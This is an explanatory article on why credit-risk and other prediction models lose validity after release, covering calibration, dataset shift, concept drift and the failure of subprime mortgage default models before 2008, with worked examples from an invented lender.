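# Why AI models stop being valid after deployment: credit models and changing economic conditions

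## What makes a credit model valid, and what is "deploy and forget"?

A credit model is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a loan. Lenders fit it to records of past loans and apply it to new applicants. Engineers build similar models for fraud, retail demand and medical risk, and all of them depend on the relationship between recorded facts and outcomes staying roughly the same as it was in the data. When that relationship changes, a model that passed every test before release becomes wrong, even though the model itself is the same. Credit is useful for studying this problem because loans run for years and the economy can change a great deal in that time.

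### How lenders build and use a credit model

The builder starts with a set of past borrowers and collects what a lender could have known about each one on the day of the decision. These facts, such as existing debts, missed payments, length of credit history and recent applications for credit, are the model's features. The builder then follows each borrower through a performance window, a fixed period of one or more years, and assigns a default label of 1 if the borrower fell seriously behind in that time and 0 otherwise. A fitting procedure searches for the function that best predicts the labels from the features. For a new applicant, this function returns a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay within the window.

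US credit scores target a specific label. As Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, describe it, a consumer counts as a defaulter if any debt goes 90 or more days overdue within the next eight quarters. They built a machine-learning model of the same outcome from 79 features in credit files. If X stands for the features on record at the end of one quarter, and Y equals 1 when a default occurs in any of the eight quarters that follow, the model estimates

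PD(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

What a credit model predicts depends heavily on the choice of label and time window. In a panel of one million US households, 7.8% had a debt 90 days overdue at a given moment, while 18.4% had one at some point in the following eight quarters. A car lender wants to know the chance that a borrower will default on a particular new car loan, which neither figure measures.

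The lender uses the PD to decide whether to approve the loan, how much to lend and at what price. In the United States, the amount and the interest rate depend mostly on the credit score, even for mortgages and vehicle loans, according to Albanesi and Vamossy.

A long window also delays every model, so even a newly released one describes borrowers from two years earlier. Labels for borrowers observed at the end of the second quarter of 2006 are complete only at the end of the second quarter of 2008. The first applicants a lender could score with a model trained on these labels apply in the third quarter of 2008, and their outcomes run into 2010.

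A credit model's features leave out much of what determines whether people repay. US law keeps salary, occupation and employment history out of credit scores, so layoffs can affect scores only by changing people's debts and payments. An economic regime is a period in which interest rates, employment, lending practice and borrower behaviour stay broadly similar. A PD fitted within one regime reflects that regime's conditions, even though no feature records them.

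### An invented lender

All worked examples from here on use one invented lender. It has made 10,000 loans of equal size and follows each for two years. Its model sorts borrowers into a safe band, with a PD of 5%, and a risky band, with a PD of 20%. The lender loses 60% of each loan that defaults. It charges each band its expected loss (the PD times 60%) plus a margin of 2 percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the lender collects the charge on every loan at the start.

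| | Safe band | Risky band | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| PD | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Expected defaults | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Expected loss per 100 lent | 3.0 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Charge per 100 lent | 5.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| Default rate at which the margin is gone | 8.3% | 23.3% | 11.3% |

Dividing the charge by 60% gives the last row. In both bands, the margin covers an error of 3.3 percentage points in the PD. Defaults would have to rise by two thirds to use up that margin in the safe band, but only by one sixth in the risky band.

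### Discrimination and calibration

A PD can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, counting ties as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly has 1.

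The invented lender's AUC is about 0.66, which is modest, as one would expect from a model with only two grades. Half of its 800 defaulters are in the risky band, and 7,600 of its 9,200 non-defaulters (82.6%) are in the safe band. If we draw one person at random from each group, the model ranks them correctly, with the defaulter in the risky band and the non-defaulter in the safe one, in 0.5 × 0.826 = 41.3% of draws. In half of all draws, both people come from the same band and tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.413 + 0.25.

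A credit model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the default rates that follow. If the model assigns a 5% probability of default to a group of borrowers, about 5 in 100 of them should default.

A model can rank borrowers correctly without predicting their default rates accurately, and vice versa. Suppose the lender's model gave PDs of 2.5% and 10% when the true rates were still 5% and 20%. The borrowers' order and the AUC would be unchanged, but the lender would charge the safe band 3.5 against a loss of 3, and the risky band 8 against a loss of 12. Over the whole book it would lose 0.4 per 100 lent instead of earning the planned 2, and it would have set aside only half the reserves it needed. Suppose instead that the model gave everybody a PD of 8%. Its predictions would match the overall default rate exactly, but its AUC would be 0.5. The lender would charge everyone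 6.8, and a rival able to tell the bands apart could attract the safe borrowers with a lower price, leaving the lender to charge 6.8 on loans with a loss of 12.

Different decisions depend on different properties. A rule such as "approve the safest 80% of applicants" requires only an accurate ranking. Prices and loss reserves require accurate probabilities, as does a fixed cut-off, such as refusing anyone with a PD above 15%.

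A credit score only ranks borrowers, but lenders use it to set interest rates, so they must attach a default rate to each range of scores, usually from their own past loans. Those default rates can become outdated even when the ranking is still sound. Albanesi and Vamossy found large gaps between the default rates implied by a widely used score and the rates that followed, especially among borrowers with low scores. For their own model, the gap was at most five percentage points in every risk category. They also report that the score puts 41% of consumers in the wrong category, but this figure is less certain because an individual's true probability of default can't be observed and has to be estimated with a model.

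### Validity belongs to a use and its conditions

Technical standards define validity more narrowly than everyday speech, where a valid model is simply a good one and the word suggests something permanent. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of validation, which is confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The chapter defines reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

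NIST mistakenly attributes both definitions to "the same standard". The validation definition comes from ISO 9000, a quality management vocabulary, and the reliability definition comes from a separate vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022), which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The notes to the reliability entry are stricter than the definition. They specify that the units of the time interval should be clearly stated and that the "given conditions" include stress levels, environmental conditions and maintenance.

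The IEC's online dictionary also carries the ISO definition of validation. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) adds that the purpose is to give confidence that a system can do its intended job in its operational environment, and that the conditions of use can be real or simulated. An older entry, since retired, Electropedia's *validation* (2015), noted that different intended uses may require several validations. This applies to credit scores, which employers and insurers also use, as Albanesi and Vamossy observe. Evidence that a score ranks borrowers by default risk does not show that it ranks job applicants by anything an employer cares about.

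Some of this wording will soon be out of date, because ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has replaced the 2015 edition, which NIST quotes, and changed some of its definitions, and NIST is revising its framework. The argument here relies only on validity being tied to a stated use and stated conditions.

Here, validity means the degree to which evidence supports using a model's output for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Validation is the work of gathering that evidence. For the invented lender, a full claim might be that the PDs are close enough to the truth to price two-year loans for applicants like those in the training data, while interest rates and employment stay near their levels in the training years. The lender also needs to define "close enough" as a number, because without a written limit on the error it can tolerate, there is no requirement to validate the model against.

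A claim of that form can expire. If employment falls sharply, the existing evidence no longer covers the model's use, however good its record. The PDs may still be accurate, but the lender has no grounds for saying so until it gathers new evidence. Unlike the parts that reliability engineering was developed for, a formula does not wear out, so nearly all of the danger for a credit model comes from changes in the "given conditions". *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) makes the same distinction when it traces model risk to two sources: errors in the model, and the use of a correct model in conditions beyond its design scope.

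NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A robust credit model would maintain its performance across several economic regimes. Showing this requires evidence from several regimes, but the most common test before release uses data from only one.

### What a random held-out test can establish

In that test, the builder shuffles the past loans, sets some aside (often 20%), fits the model on the rest and then measures its performance on the loans set aside. The test works well for its purpose of catching overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training loans and does badly on other loans.

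A random held-out test draws its borrowers from the same period as the training data, so it estimates the model's average error over borrowers from that period, E_past. The model's average error over the borrowers it scores after release, E_use, equals E_past if the mix of borrowers and the relationship between their features and default stay the same. The test provides no evidence about whether they will.

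A larger test set makes the estimate of E_past more precise, but it doesn't show how far E_use is from E_past. If the invented lender sets aside 2,000 loans, it should see about 160 defaults, and chance alone will move the measured default rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points either way (one standard error). With 200,000 loans, the standard error drops to 0.06 percentage points. A large test set can even do harm, because readers can mistake its narrow error bars for certainty about the future.

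Randomly splitting the loans into training and held-out sets also hides patterns that hold only in the period sampled. Loans from the same quarter share an unemployment rate, a level of house prices and a set of lending rules. If a feature predicts repayment only under those conditions, it will do so in both the training and held-out loans, so a model that uses it will score well. NIST asks that accuracy figures come with test sets "representative of conditions of expected use". A random split meets that standard only if the model will be used under the same conditions as the sample.

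Albanesi and Vamossy randomly split one quarter's data 80 to 20 to fit their model and choose its settings, then tested it on data from eight quarters later. This is an out-of-time test, which uses data from a later period than the training data. They report that the conventional score had an average AUC of about 0.85, which dropped notably during the 2007–2009 crisis, while their own model averaged about 0.91 and stayed stable. A single average, or a random split over the pooled years, would have hidden the drop. However, they refitted their model for each quarter, using data from eight quarters earlier, so its stability is evidence about regular refitting and leaves open how a single model would have performed without it.

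### The practice of "deploy and forget"

"Deploy and forget" is the common practice of releasing a model once it has passed its tests and not checking afterwards whether it still works. A lender that compares PDs with outcomes every quarter is not doing this, even if it decides each time to keep the old formula.

People in the industry use variants of the phrase "deploy and forget". Deepchecks' *How to Monitor ML Models in Production* describes data science teams that move on to the next project and companies that then learn of a critical error only after it has done serious damage. Evidently AI's *Machine Learning Monitoring* attributes the neglect to inexperience, since most industries are still new to running such models and treat maintenance as an afterthought. Both companies make monitoring tools and benefit if the problem looks widespread, so their accounts are better evidence that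 the practice exists than of how common it is.

Banks have less excuse than most industries for deploying a model and forgetting it. Sudjianto and Zhang list ongoing monitoring as one of the three parts of model validation in banks, along with reviewing the model's design and analyzing its outcomes. They also reasonably accept that effort should match risk, but even a minor model still needs basic outcome checks and periodic monitoring, though it may need little more. An older view treats validation as part of development. The retired 2015 Electropedia entry included a note that engineers normally validate during the final stage of development, which makes validation sound like something done only once. The 2024 entry has no such note.

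Companies often neglect deployed models because maintenance costs money or because nobody is responsible for it. O'Reilly's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning systems, describes a company that relied on consultants for a model to predict demand for its stock. The model came to overestimate demand for some items, which expired unsold, and underestimate it for others, which lost the company sales. The inventory team corrected the predictions by hand until they became too bad to use. Nobody at the company had been responsible for keeping the model accurate, and by then all the options were expensive. The company could pay the same consultants a great deal to update the model, pay new ones even more, or hire its own team.

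A failing credit model also gives no visible sign of trouble. Software that breaks usually stops or reports an error, but a model whose PDs have become inaccurate still returns a number between 0 and 1 for every applicant, at the usual speed. O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Feedback Loop*, a chapter on running models in production, warns that quality can decline unnoticed until the business has suffered. It treats the system's health (whether it is up, how much processor time and memory it uses) as a separate level of monitoring, and a lender can track that level closely and still miss the decline. A single default doesn't reveal the decline either, because a PD of 5% means that about 1 in 20 such borrowers is expected to default.

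Lenders also have to wait longer for outcomes than most businesses do. The stock company could see expired goods on its shelves. But if the invented lender released its model in January 2027, it would not have complete two-year results for its first quarter of loans until the end of March 2029. By then it would have granted eight more quarters of loans using the same PDs.

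## Which changes in the world make a valid model wrong?

During the two years that a lender waits for outcomes, different people may start to apply, and the same kind of applicant may become more or less likely to default. Every PD can stay correct when different people apply, but PDs become wrong when the risk of a given kind of applicant changes, even if the new applications look exactly like the old ones.

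### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

Statisticians define these changes in terms of the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of drawing a borrower with features x and outcome y. It is the product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

P(x) is the mix of applicants. For the invented lender, 80% are in the safe band and 20% are in the risky band. P(y | x) is the chance of each outcome y for applicants with features x, and the PD is the lender's estimate of that chance when the outcome is default.

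Researchers have used the same names for different changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the very thing that most others require to stay fixed. Credit researchers often speak of "population drift", which Pavlidis, Tasoulis and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive consumer credit classification*, use for changes that follow from unexpected economic conditions, whichever part of the distribution they affect. The definitions here compare the training data ("old") with the applicants the model scores after release ("new"):

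- Covariate shift: P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x).
- Concept drift: P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x) for at least some x.
- Prior-probability shift, or label shift: P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y).

Moreno-Torres and colleagues count a change as concept drift only if P(x) stays the same. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) does not require this. Its wider definition suits credit better, because a recession changes both who borrows and how risky they are.

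Label shift splits the joint distribution the other way round, as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). This suits problems in which the outcome causes the features. For example, a disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic raises the share of people who are sick, P(y), but doesn't change the symptoms sick people show, P(x | y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues define label shift only for problems of this kind, and covariate shift only for problems in which the features cause the outcome. Credit files fit neither description neatly. Heavy debt helps to cause a default, but a missed payment is often an early sign of the money trouble that later leads to default.

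A label shift also changes the PDs that a lender should be using. If the odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, Bayes' rule gives

new odds at x = old odds at x × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds).

Suppose the invented lender's overall default rate doubles from 8% to 16%, while the mix of features among defaulters and among non-defaulters stays the same. Each band then has half of the 1,600 defaulters, and the safe band has 82.6% of the 8,400 non-defaulters. The safe band has 7,739 loans, of which 10.3% default, and the risky band has 2,261, of which 35.4% default. The share of loans in each band and the default rate within each band have both changed, so this label shift is also concept drift. The AUC stays at 0.66 because it depends only on how the features of defaulters compare with those of non-defaulters.

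*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a change can be both label shift and covariate shift. The overlap is narrow because label shift multiplies the odds in the odds formula, which leaves them unchanged only if they are zero or infinite. P(y | x) therefore stays the same under label shift only where the features determine the outcome with certainty, which the information in a credit file does not do.

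Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y | x) were rarer than the other types and impossible to solve. Gama and colleagues expect mixtures of changes in practice. Their view is more realistic for credit, because layoffs can bring a lender new kinds of applicants while making its usual applicants riskier.

### The economy as a missing feature

Repayment also depends on the state of the economy over the life of the loan, including unemployment, interest rates and house prices. If m stands for that state, the borrower's risk is P(y = 1 | x, m). If the training records contain x and y but not m, the fitting procedure can estimate only an average over the states in the data:

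PD(x) = Σ P(y = 1 | x, m) × P_old(m | x), summed over all states m.

The last term is the share of training borrowers with features x whose loans ran during state m. A state that never occurred in the training years has a weight of zero, no matter how likely it is to occur next.

Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call such an unrecorded variable a hidden context. One of their examples is a program that moved work from overloaded computers to idle ones. It had only the queue lengths to go on, but the length that indicated an overload depended on the kind of work the machines were doing, which varied over time. Credit files likewise leave out economic conditions that affect what their entries mean. A household with large debts and no missed payments may be managing comfortably when jobs are plentiful but be one layoff away from default when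 jobs are scarce.

Suppose the invented lender's true default rates are 5% and 20% in calm years, and 8% and 32% in a downturn. A model fitted only to calm years gives PDs of 5% and 20%. If a quarter of the training loans in each band had run through a downturn, the PDs would be 5.75% and 23%, which are too high in calm years and too low in a downturn. A lender pricing on these averages would earn 2.72 per 100 lent in calm years and lose 0.16 in a downturn. If future lending had the same three-to-one mix of calm and downturn, it would earn exactly the planned 2 on average. The averages are therefore sound for pricing over a long period with the same mix of good and bad years as the training data, but not for predicting defaults in any one year.

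Lenders can also put m into the model. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes several established methods, including survival models, which estimate when a borrower will default and can take economic data as inputs. Another is the Vasicek model, which underlies the capital formulas in bank regulation and ties every borrower's risk to one shared economic factor. In its usual form, a borrower whose PD averages p over all states has, in state m, a default probability of

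Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the state of the economy in standard deviations from average (negative values are worse than average), and ρ sets how strongly borrowers depend on this shared factor. With ρ = 0.15 and an economy one standard deviation worse than average (m = −1), a PD of 5% rises to 8.6% and a PD of 20% rises to 31%.

Adding m has two limits. When the lender makes its decision, it knows the current unemployment rate but not the rate over the next two years, so it must use a forecast or a set of scenarios. The Vasicek formula with a single ρ also moves all default probabilities in the same direction and never changes the ranking of borrowers by risk, so it cannot represent a downturn in which supposedly safe borrowers default more often than those ranked riskier.

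Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on what the lender records. If the file included m, a move from calm to downturn would be covariate shift, since P(y | x, m) would stay fixed and only the mix of states would change. Conversely, recording less detail can turn covariate shift into concept drift. Suppose half the borrowers in the invented lender's risky band have a true risk of 10% and half have 30%, which gives the band its 20%. If the riskier half grows to three quarters of the band, the band's default rate rises to 25%, although nobody's individual risk has changed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) shows that a summary of the full features is sure to keep its old default rates after any covariate shift in those features if and only if it retains everything they reveal about default, which the lender's two broad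 bands do not.

Real examples are therefore hard to classify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which a model that rates people by income slowly fails. But if prices and rents rise too, an income of 30,000 leaves a household less to spare than it used to. The risk associated with that income has then changed, which is concept drift.

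### Three changes to the invented lender's loans

The table shows the invented lender under three separate changes. In each case, the lender keeps its PDs of 5% and 20% and its charges of 5 and 14 per 100 lent.

| | Training years | Riskier people apply | Risk rises in both bands | Bands reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part that changes | None | P(x) | P(y given x) | P(y given x) |
| Mix, safe/risky | 80/20 | 60/40 | 80/20 | 80/20 |
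| True default rate, safe band | 5% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| True default rate, risky band | 20% | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| Defaults the model predicts | 8% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Defaults that follow | 8% | 11% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Margin per 100 lent | +2.00 | +2.00 | −0.88 | −1.84 |

When the mix moves to 60/40, the lender has 300 defaults in the safe band and 800 in the risky one, for a total of 1,100, over a third more than before. Every PD is still right, and the model predicts the increase, because the average PD over the new mix is 11%, the same as the actual default rate. The average charge rises from 6.8 to 8.6 per 100 lent and the average loss from 4.8 to 6.6, so the 2-point margin holds. The lender still has to set aside larger reserves, and if it had promised its investors a default rate of 8%, it would break that promise even though the model's predictions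 were correct.

When the default rates rise to 8% and 32% and the mix stays the same, the lender has 640 defaults in each band, or 12.8% of all loans. It loses 7.68 per 100 lent to defaults and collects 6.80 in charges. The safe band still makes 0.2 per 100 lent, because it charges 5 and loses 4.8 to defaults. The risky band has a net loss of 5.2 per 100 lent, which outweighs the safe band's profit.

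The AUC rises slightly here, so it does not reveal the problem. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns lenders against relying only on a ranking measure or only on a measure such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The invented lender's Brier score worsens from 0.070 to 0.0925 when riskier people apply, even though all its PDs are correct.

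The last column shows the effects of a more unusual economy. Suppose the safe band consists largely of salaried workers with long, clean records, and layoffs fall mostly on them, while a relief programme protects borrowers in the risky band. Defaults rise to 15% in the safe band and fall to 12% in the risky one. There are 1,440 defaults in total, and the AUC drops below 0.5, so the model ranks borrowers slightly worse than chance. The lender loses 4 per 100 on loans it considers safe and makes 6.8 per 100 on those it considers risky.

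A lender that saw only the total might lend only to the safe band, which would increase its loss from 1.84 to 4 per 100 lent. It might instead multiply every PD by 1.8, a simple form of recalibration. The predicted total would then match the actual total, but the model would predict 9% for the band where 15% default and 36% for the band where 12% do.

### Both parts changing in US mortgages

Real loans are usually affected by several changes at once. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compares mortgages from the second quarters of 2006 and 2010, using records from Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, and the paper attributes most of the fall to banks turning away high-risk applicants after the 2008 financial crisis.

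Among borrowers with a FICO score (a widely used US credit score) below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% for 2006 loans to 2.77% for 2010 loans. Lesnik and Schäfer applied a model fitted to the 2006 loans to the low-score borrowers of 2010, and it predicted a rate of only 2.4%. If that model was accurate for 2006, the improvement in the borrowers' recorded features should have cut the default rate by about 4 percentage points, but borrowers with the same features became riskier, which raised it by about 0.4 points. The actual rate was about 15% higher than predicted, which would use up nearly all of the invented lender's margin in its risky band.

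The direction of the change also differed between groups. Borrowers whose debt payments took up a large share of their income defaulted more often than the 2006 model implied, while those who had borrowed little relative to the value of their homes defaulted less often. Such differences can eventually make a model rank borrowers in the wrong order, as well as misestimate their risk of default.

These results illustrate how the two shifts can offset each other, but the evidence for the 0.4-point rise is modest. Both researchers are affiliated with Stratyfy, a vendor in this field, and they give no margin of error for the gap. They also do not state how long they followed each loan. A mortgage from mid-2006 was about two years old when the crisis peaked, so if the 2006 labels include those years, the "pre-crisis" model was trained partly on crisis outcomes. The gap could also arise if the 2006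 training data had few examples of the careful borrowers with low scores who could still get a mortgage in 2010.

### When a change in the mix is enough to do harm

The invented lender's model stays valid after a move to 60/40 because it has only two bands, with thousands of past loans in each. A flexible model divides borrowers much more finely, so some of its estimates depend on very few loans. Covariate shift can then cause losses even though P(y | x) is fixed, because the model's estimate of it was never good for the people who now apply.

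Suppose a more detailed version of the lender's model identifies a small group of borrowers, such as recent graduates with large loans, whose true PD is 20%. The training data include 20 such borrowers. Four defaults would be typical, but about one time in five, a sample this size has two or fewer. If two default, the model estimates the group's PD at 10%, so the lender charges 8 per 100 lent, expecting to lose 6, but actually loses 12. While the group makes up 0.2% of the loans, this mistake costs about 0.01 per 100 lent across the whole book, and no test before release would detect it. If the group grows to 20% of the loans, the same mistake costs 1.2 per 100 lent, more than half of the planned margin.

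The approval rule can leave a model with no data for some applicants. A lender learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them, so with a fixed cut-off, the training data contain no outcomes for anyone beyond it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that the usual correction for an unrepresentative sample fails here. That correction gives extra weight to underrepresented borrowers, but the sample contains no borrowers beyond the cut-off to weight. If the lender later relaxes its cut-off, perhaps to win business, the model has to extrapolate to the new borrowers.

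Covariate shift does harm through errors in the fitted model, which arise either because data were scarce or because the formula was too simple to fit every region well and fit best where the data were densest. It doesn't move the best dividing line between groups, because the best decision for a given x depends only on P(y | x), which stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the damage with two overlapping groups, one of which moves closer to the other so that the best dividing line moves too. But moving one group changes P(y | x), so their example doesn't quite illustrate covariate shift.

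In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) compared a simple linear rule with a more flexible tree model on loan applications. The tree was more accurate at first, but its advantage began to shrink as the population changed. This would be expected if the tree had fitted fine details of the period it was trained on, but the borrowers' underlying risks may also have changed, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. A *Comment* on the paper, written from the perspective of credit-scoring practice, argues that much of a modeller's skill is in anticipating such shifts and building models that are relatively insensitive to them. It adds that the data can change suddenly even when the applicants stay the same, because lenders may change their systems and procedures at any time.

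### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The speed of a change affects how much a lender loses before it has evidence of the change. In a sudden change, the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and default shifts within weeks or months, as when a wave of layoffs raises the default rate in the safe band from 5% to 8%. The change also affects loans granted over the previous two years. These are still inside their performance windows, so some will default in conditions that nobody expected when they were approved.

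The relationship a model has learned can also change without such a break. Gama and colleagues separate two forms of this. In incremental change, the relationship passes through many small intermediate steps. In gradual change, the old and new relationships alternate for a while before the new one takes over. In credit, gradual change might appear as an industry declines and some months bring layoffs while others look normal.

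Gradual changes are especially hard to catch in time for a lender that has to wait two years for labels. Suppose the safe band's true default rate starts at 5% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point every quarter. The newest complete results come from loans granted eight quarters earlier, so they understate the current risk by 2 points. The band stops making money when its default rate reaches 8.3%, after a little over three years. The latest complete results then show a rate of about 6.3%, which still looks profitable.

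Recurring change brings back a relationship that held before. Widmer and Kubat designed learning programs for this possibility. The programs base their current rule on a window of recent examples, shrink the window when accuracy drops sharply, and can store old rules in case an earlier context returns. A lender that trains only on its latest few years of data discards the older records that could serve the same purpose, including any evidence from the last downturn.

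*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) classifies seasonal effects in credit as recurring drift and long economic cycles as gradual drift. Cycles fit better under recurring drift, since the main reason to keep data from one recession is that it may help in another. But recessions differ, and data from a downturn that raised risk in both bands would mislead the invented lender in a downturn that reversed the bands' risks.

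Gama and colleagues do not count one-off deviations as drift, and a lender that refitted its model after every bad quarter would mostly be fitting noise.

### Why past loans cannot show which change comes next

A lender cannot tell covariate shift from label shift using new applications alone, before their outcomes are known, because both can produce exactly the same new mix of features. Tasche shows that this holds even if the lender knows the new mix and the old joint distribution of features and outcomes perfectly.

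The invented lender can't work out its default rate from its applicant mix alone. Suppose the risky band grows from 20% to 22.6% of applicants. If this is covariate shift, the lender can average the old PDs over the new mix, which gives a default rate of 8.4% and leaves the margin at 2. But the label shift described earlier, in which defaults double to 16%, would also produce a 22.6% share, and the lender would then lose about 2.6 per 100 lent. An unchanged mix is no more informative, because the table shows an 80/20 split with default rates of 8%, 12.8% and 14.4%.

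*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that extra inputs without outcomes, such as more loan applications, make the estimate of the new mix more precise but cannot show which of the possible relationships between inputs and outcomes produced it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that any method that estimates a model's accuracy on new data without outcomes depends on an assumption about the type of shift, and that no single method can work for both covariate shift and label shift when the user does not know which has occurred.

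The visible size of a change also doesn't reliably indicate how much it damages a model. Forrest and Djurovic (2025) show this with a small artificial portfolio in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*. In one version, a group of low-risk borrowers grows from 1,000 to 6,010, and refitting the scorecard barely changes its formula. In another, the mix of borrowers hardly changes, but defaults in one small group rise from 5 in 100 to 47 in 142, and refitting reduces the weight on one feature from 2.25 to 0.23.

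Before the change begins, the lender has even less evidence, because it can study only its old loans. Records from several economic regimes would help it estimate P(y | x, m) for each state they cover. The lender could not use them to determine which state comes next, or how borrowers behave in a state that has not yet occurred. For example, if layoffs have never before hit salaried workers while relief protected everyone else, the lender has no past loans that show what happens when they do.

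Widmer and Kubat cite earlier proofs that no learner can keep up with a changing relationship unless there is a limit on how it can change. In their extreme example, a rule switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every case, so past cases don't help predict the next one. Economies are far more orderly than that, but loan records alone can't establish how orderly. A lender that expects the next downturn to raise risk in both bands relies on a judgement about jobs, wages and government relief, and its past loans can show only whether that judgement would have been right before.

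## Why did mortgage default models fail before the 2008 crisis?

Between 1997 and 2006, US lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages (home loans to people with recent credit problems). Financial firms pooled these loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a process called securitisation. Investors and rating agencies judged the pools using default models, which predicted far fewer defaults than occurred.

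Economists disagree about why the models failed. Some argue that selling loans changed how lenders chose borrowers, so borrowers with the same recorded features became riskier. The main competing explanation is that house prices fell and the models' training data contained no comparable fall.

### A model left unchanged from 2001 to 2006

In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue that mortgage default models failed because securitisation changed lenders' behaviour. The figures here come from the 2009 working-paper version, which covers about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans taken out between 1997 and 2006 to buy a first home. Over those years, the securitised share of all new subprime loans rose from about 30% to almost 85%. It averaged about 35% in 1997–2000, which Rajan and colleagues treat as the low-securitisation period, and about 70% afterwards.

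Rajan and colleagues fitted a logit model to 267,511 loans from the low period to predict default within 24 months. A logit model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features were the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), the interest rate, whether that rate was fixed or adjustable, and whether the loan had a penalty for early repayment. Each feature had a separate weight for low-documentation loans, on which borrowers gave no proof of income. The researchers then applied the model, with its weights unchanged, to the loans of the next six years.

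| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall in points | Shortfall as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 77% |

The true shortfall for 2006 was probably larger, because the data end in May 2008, before many of that year's loans were two years old.

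Based on their recorded features, borrowers seemed to be getting safer. Their average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2004, and the predicted default rate halved, but the actual rate fell only from 16.0% to 13.9%. Prediction errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments. Among 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher with an error about 2 percentage points larger.

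### How selling loans changes who gets them

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, which a third party can verify, from soft information, which it cannot. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios are hard. Soft information includes a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose her job, or suspicion that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a news release about the research, adds a borrower's upcoming expenses. The 2015 article treats variables as hard if lenders report them to investors and soft if they don't.

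A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to pay for soft information. Suppose that one in ten applicants in the invented lender's risky band is about to lose a job and has a 50% chance of default, while the other nine have a 20% chance. All ten have the same recorded features, but a phone call to the employer reveals which one is in trouble. For each 100 of loan requested, the lender charges 14 and would lose an average of 30 on the applicant in trouble, so turning that person away saves 16. Since this happens one time in ten, each call saves an average of 1.6 and costs 0.5.

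Now suppose that the lender sells a share α of its loans, and that investors pick them at random. The investors see the recorded features but can't tell whether the lender made the call. If they believe that it did, they will pay 102 for each 100 lent, because they expect to collect 14 and lose 12. The lender then earns 2 on every loan it sells, including loans to people it knows are about to lose their jobs. The call is now worth

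0.1 × [16(1 − α) − 2α] = 1.6 − 1.8α.

When 35% of loans are sold, the call is worth 0.97, about twice its cost. When 70% are sold, it is worth only 0.34, less than its cost, so the lender stops calling. The call breaks even when 61% of loans are sold.

Careful investors would work this out and expect a 23% default rate in the band, so they would pay only 100.2. Lenders still wouldn't make the calls, because a lender that screened its applicants would get the same price as one that did not. At 70% sold, the call would be worth 0.47, less than it costs. Rajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, lenders use soft information efficiently only if the share sold is below one threshold, and they can end up relying on hard information alone only if the share is above another.

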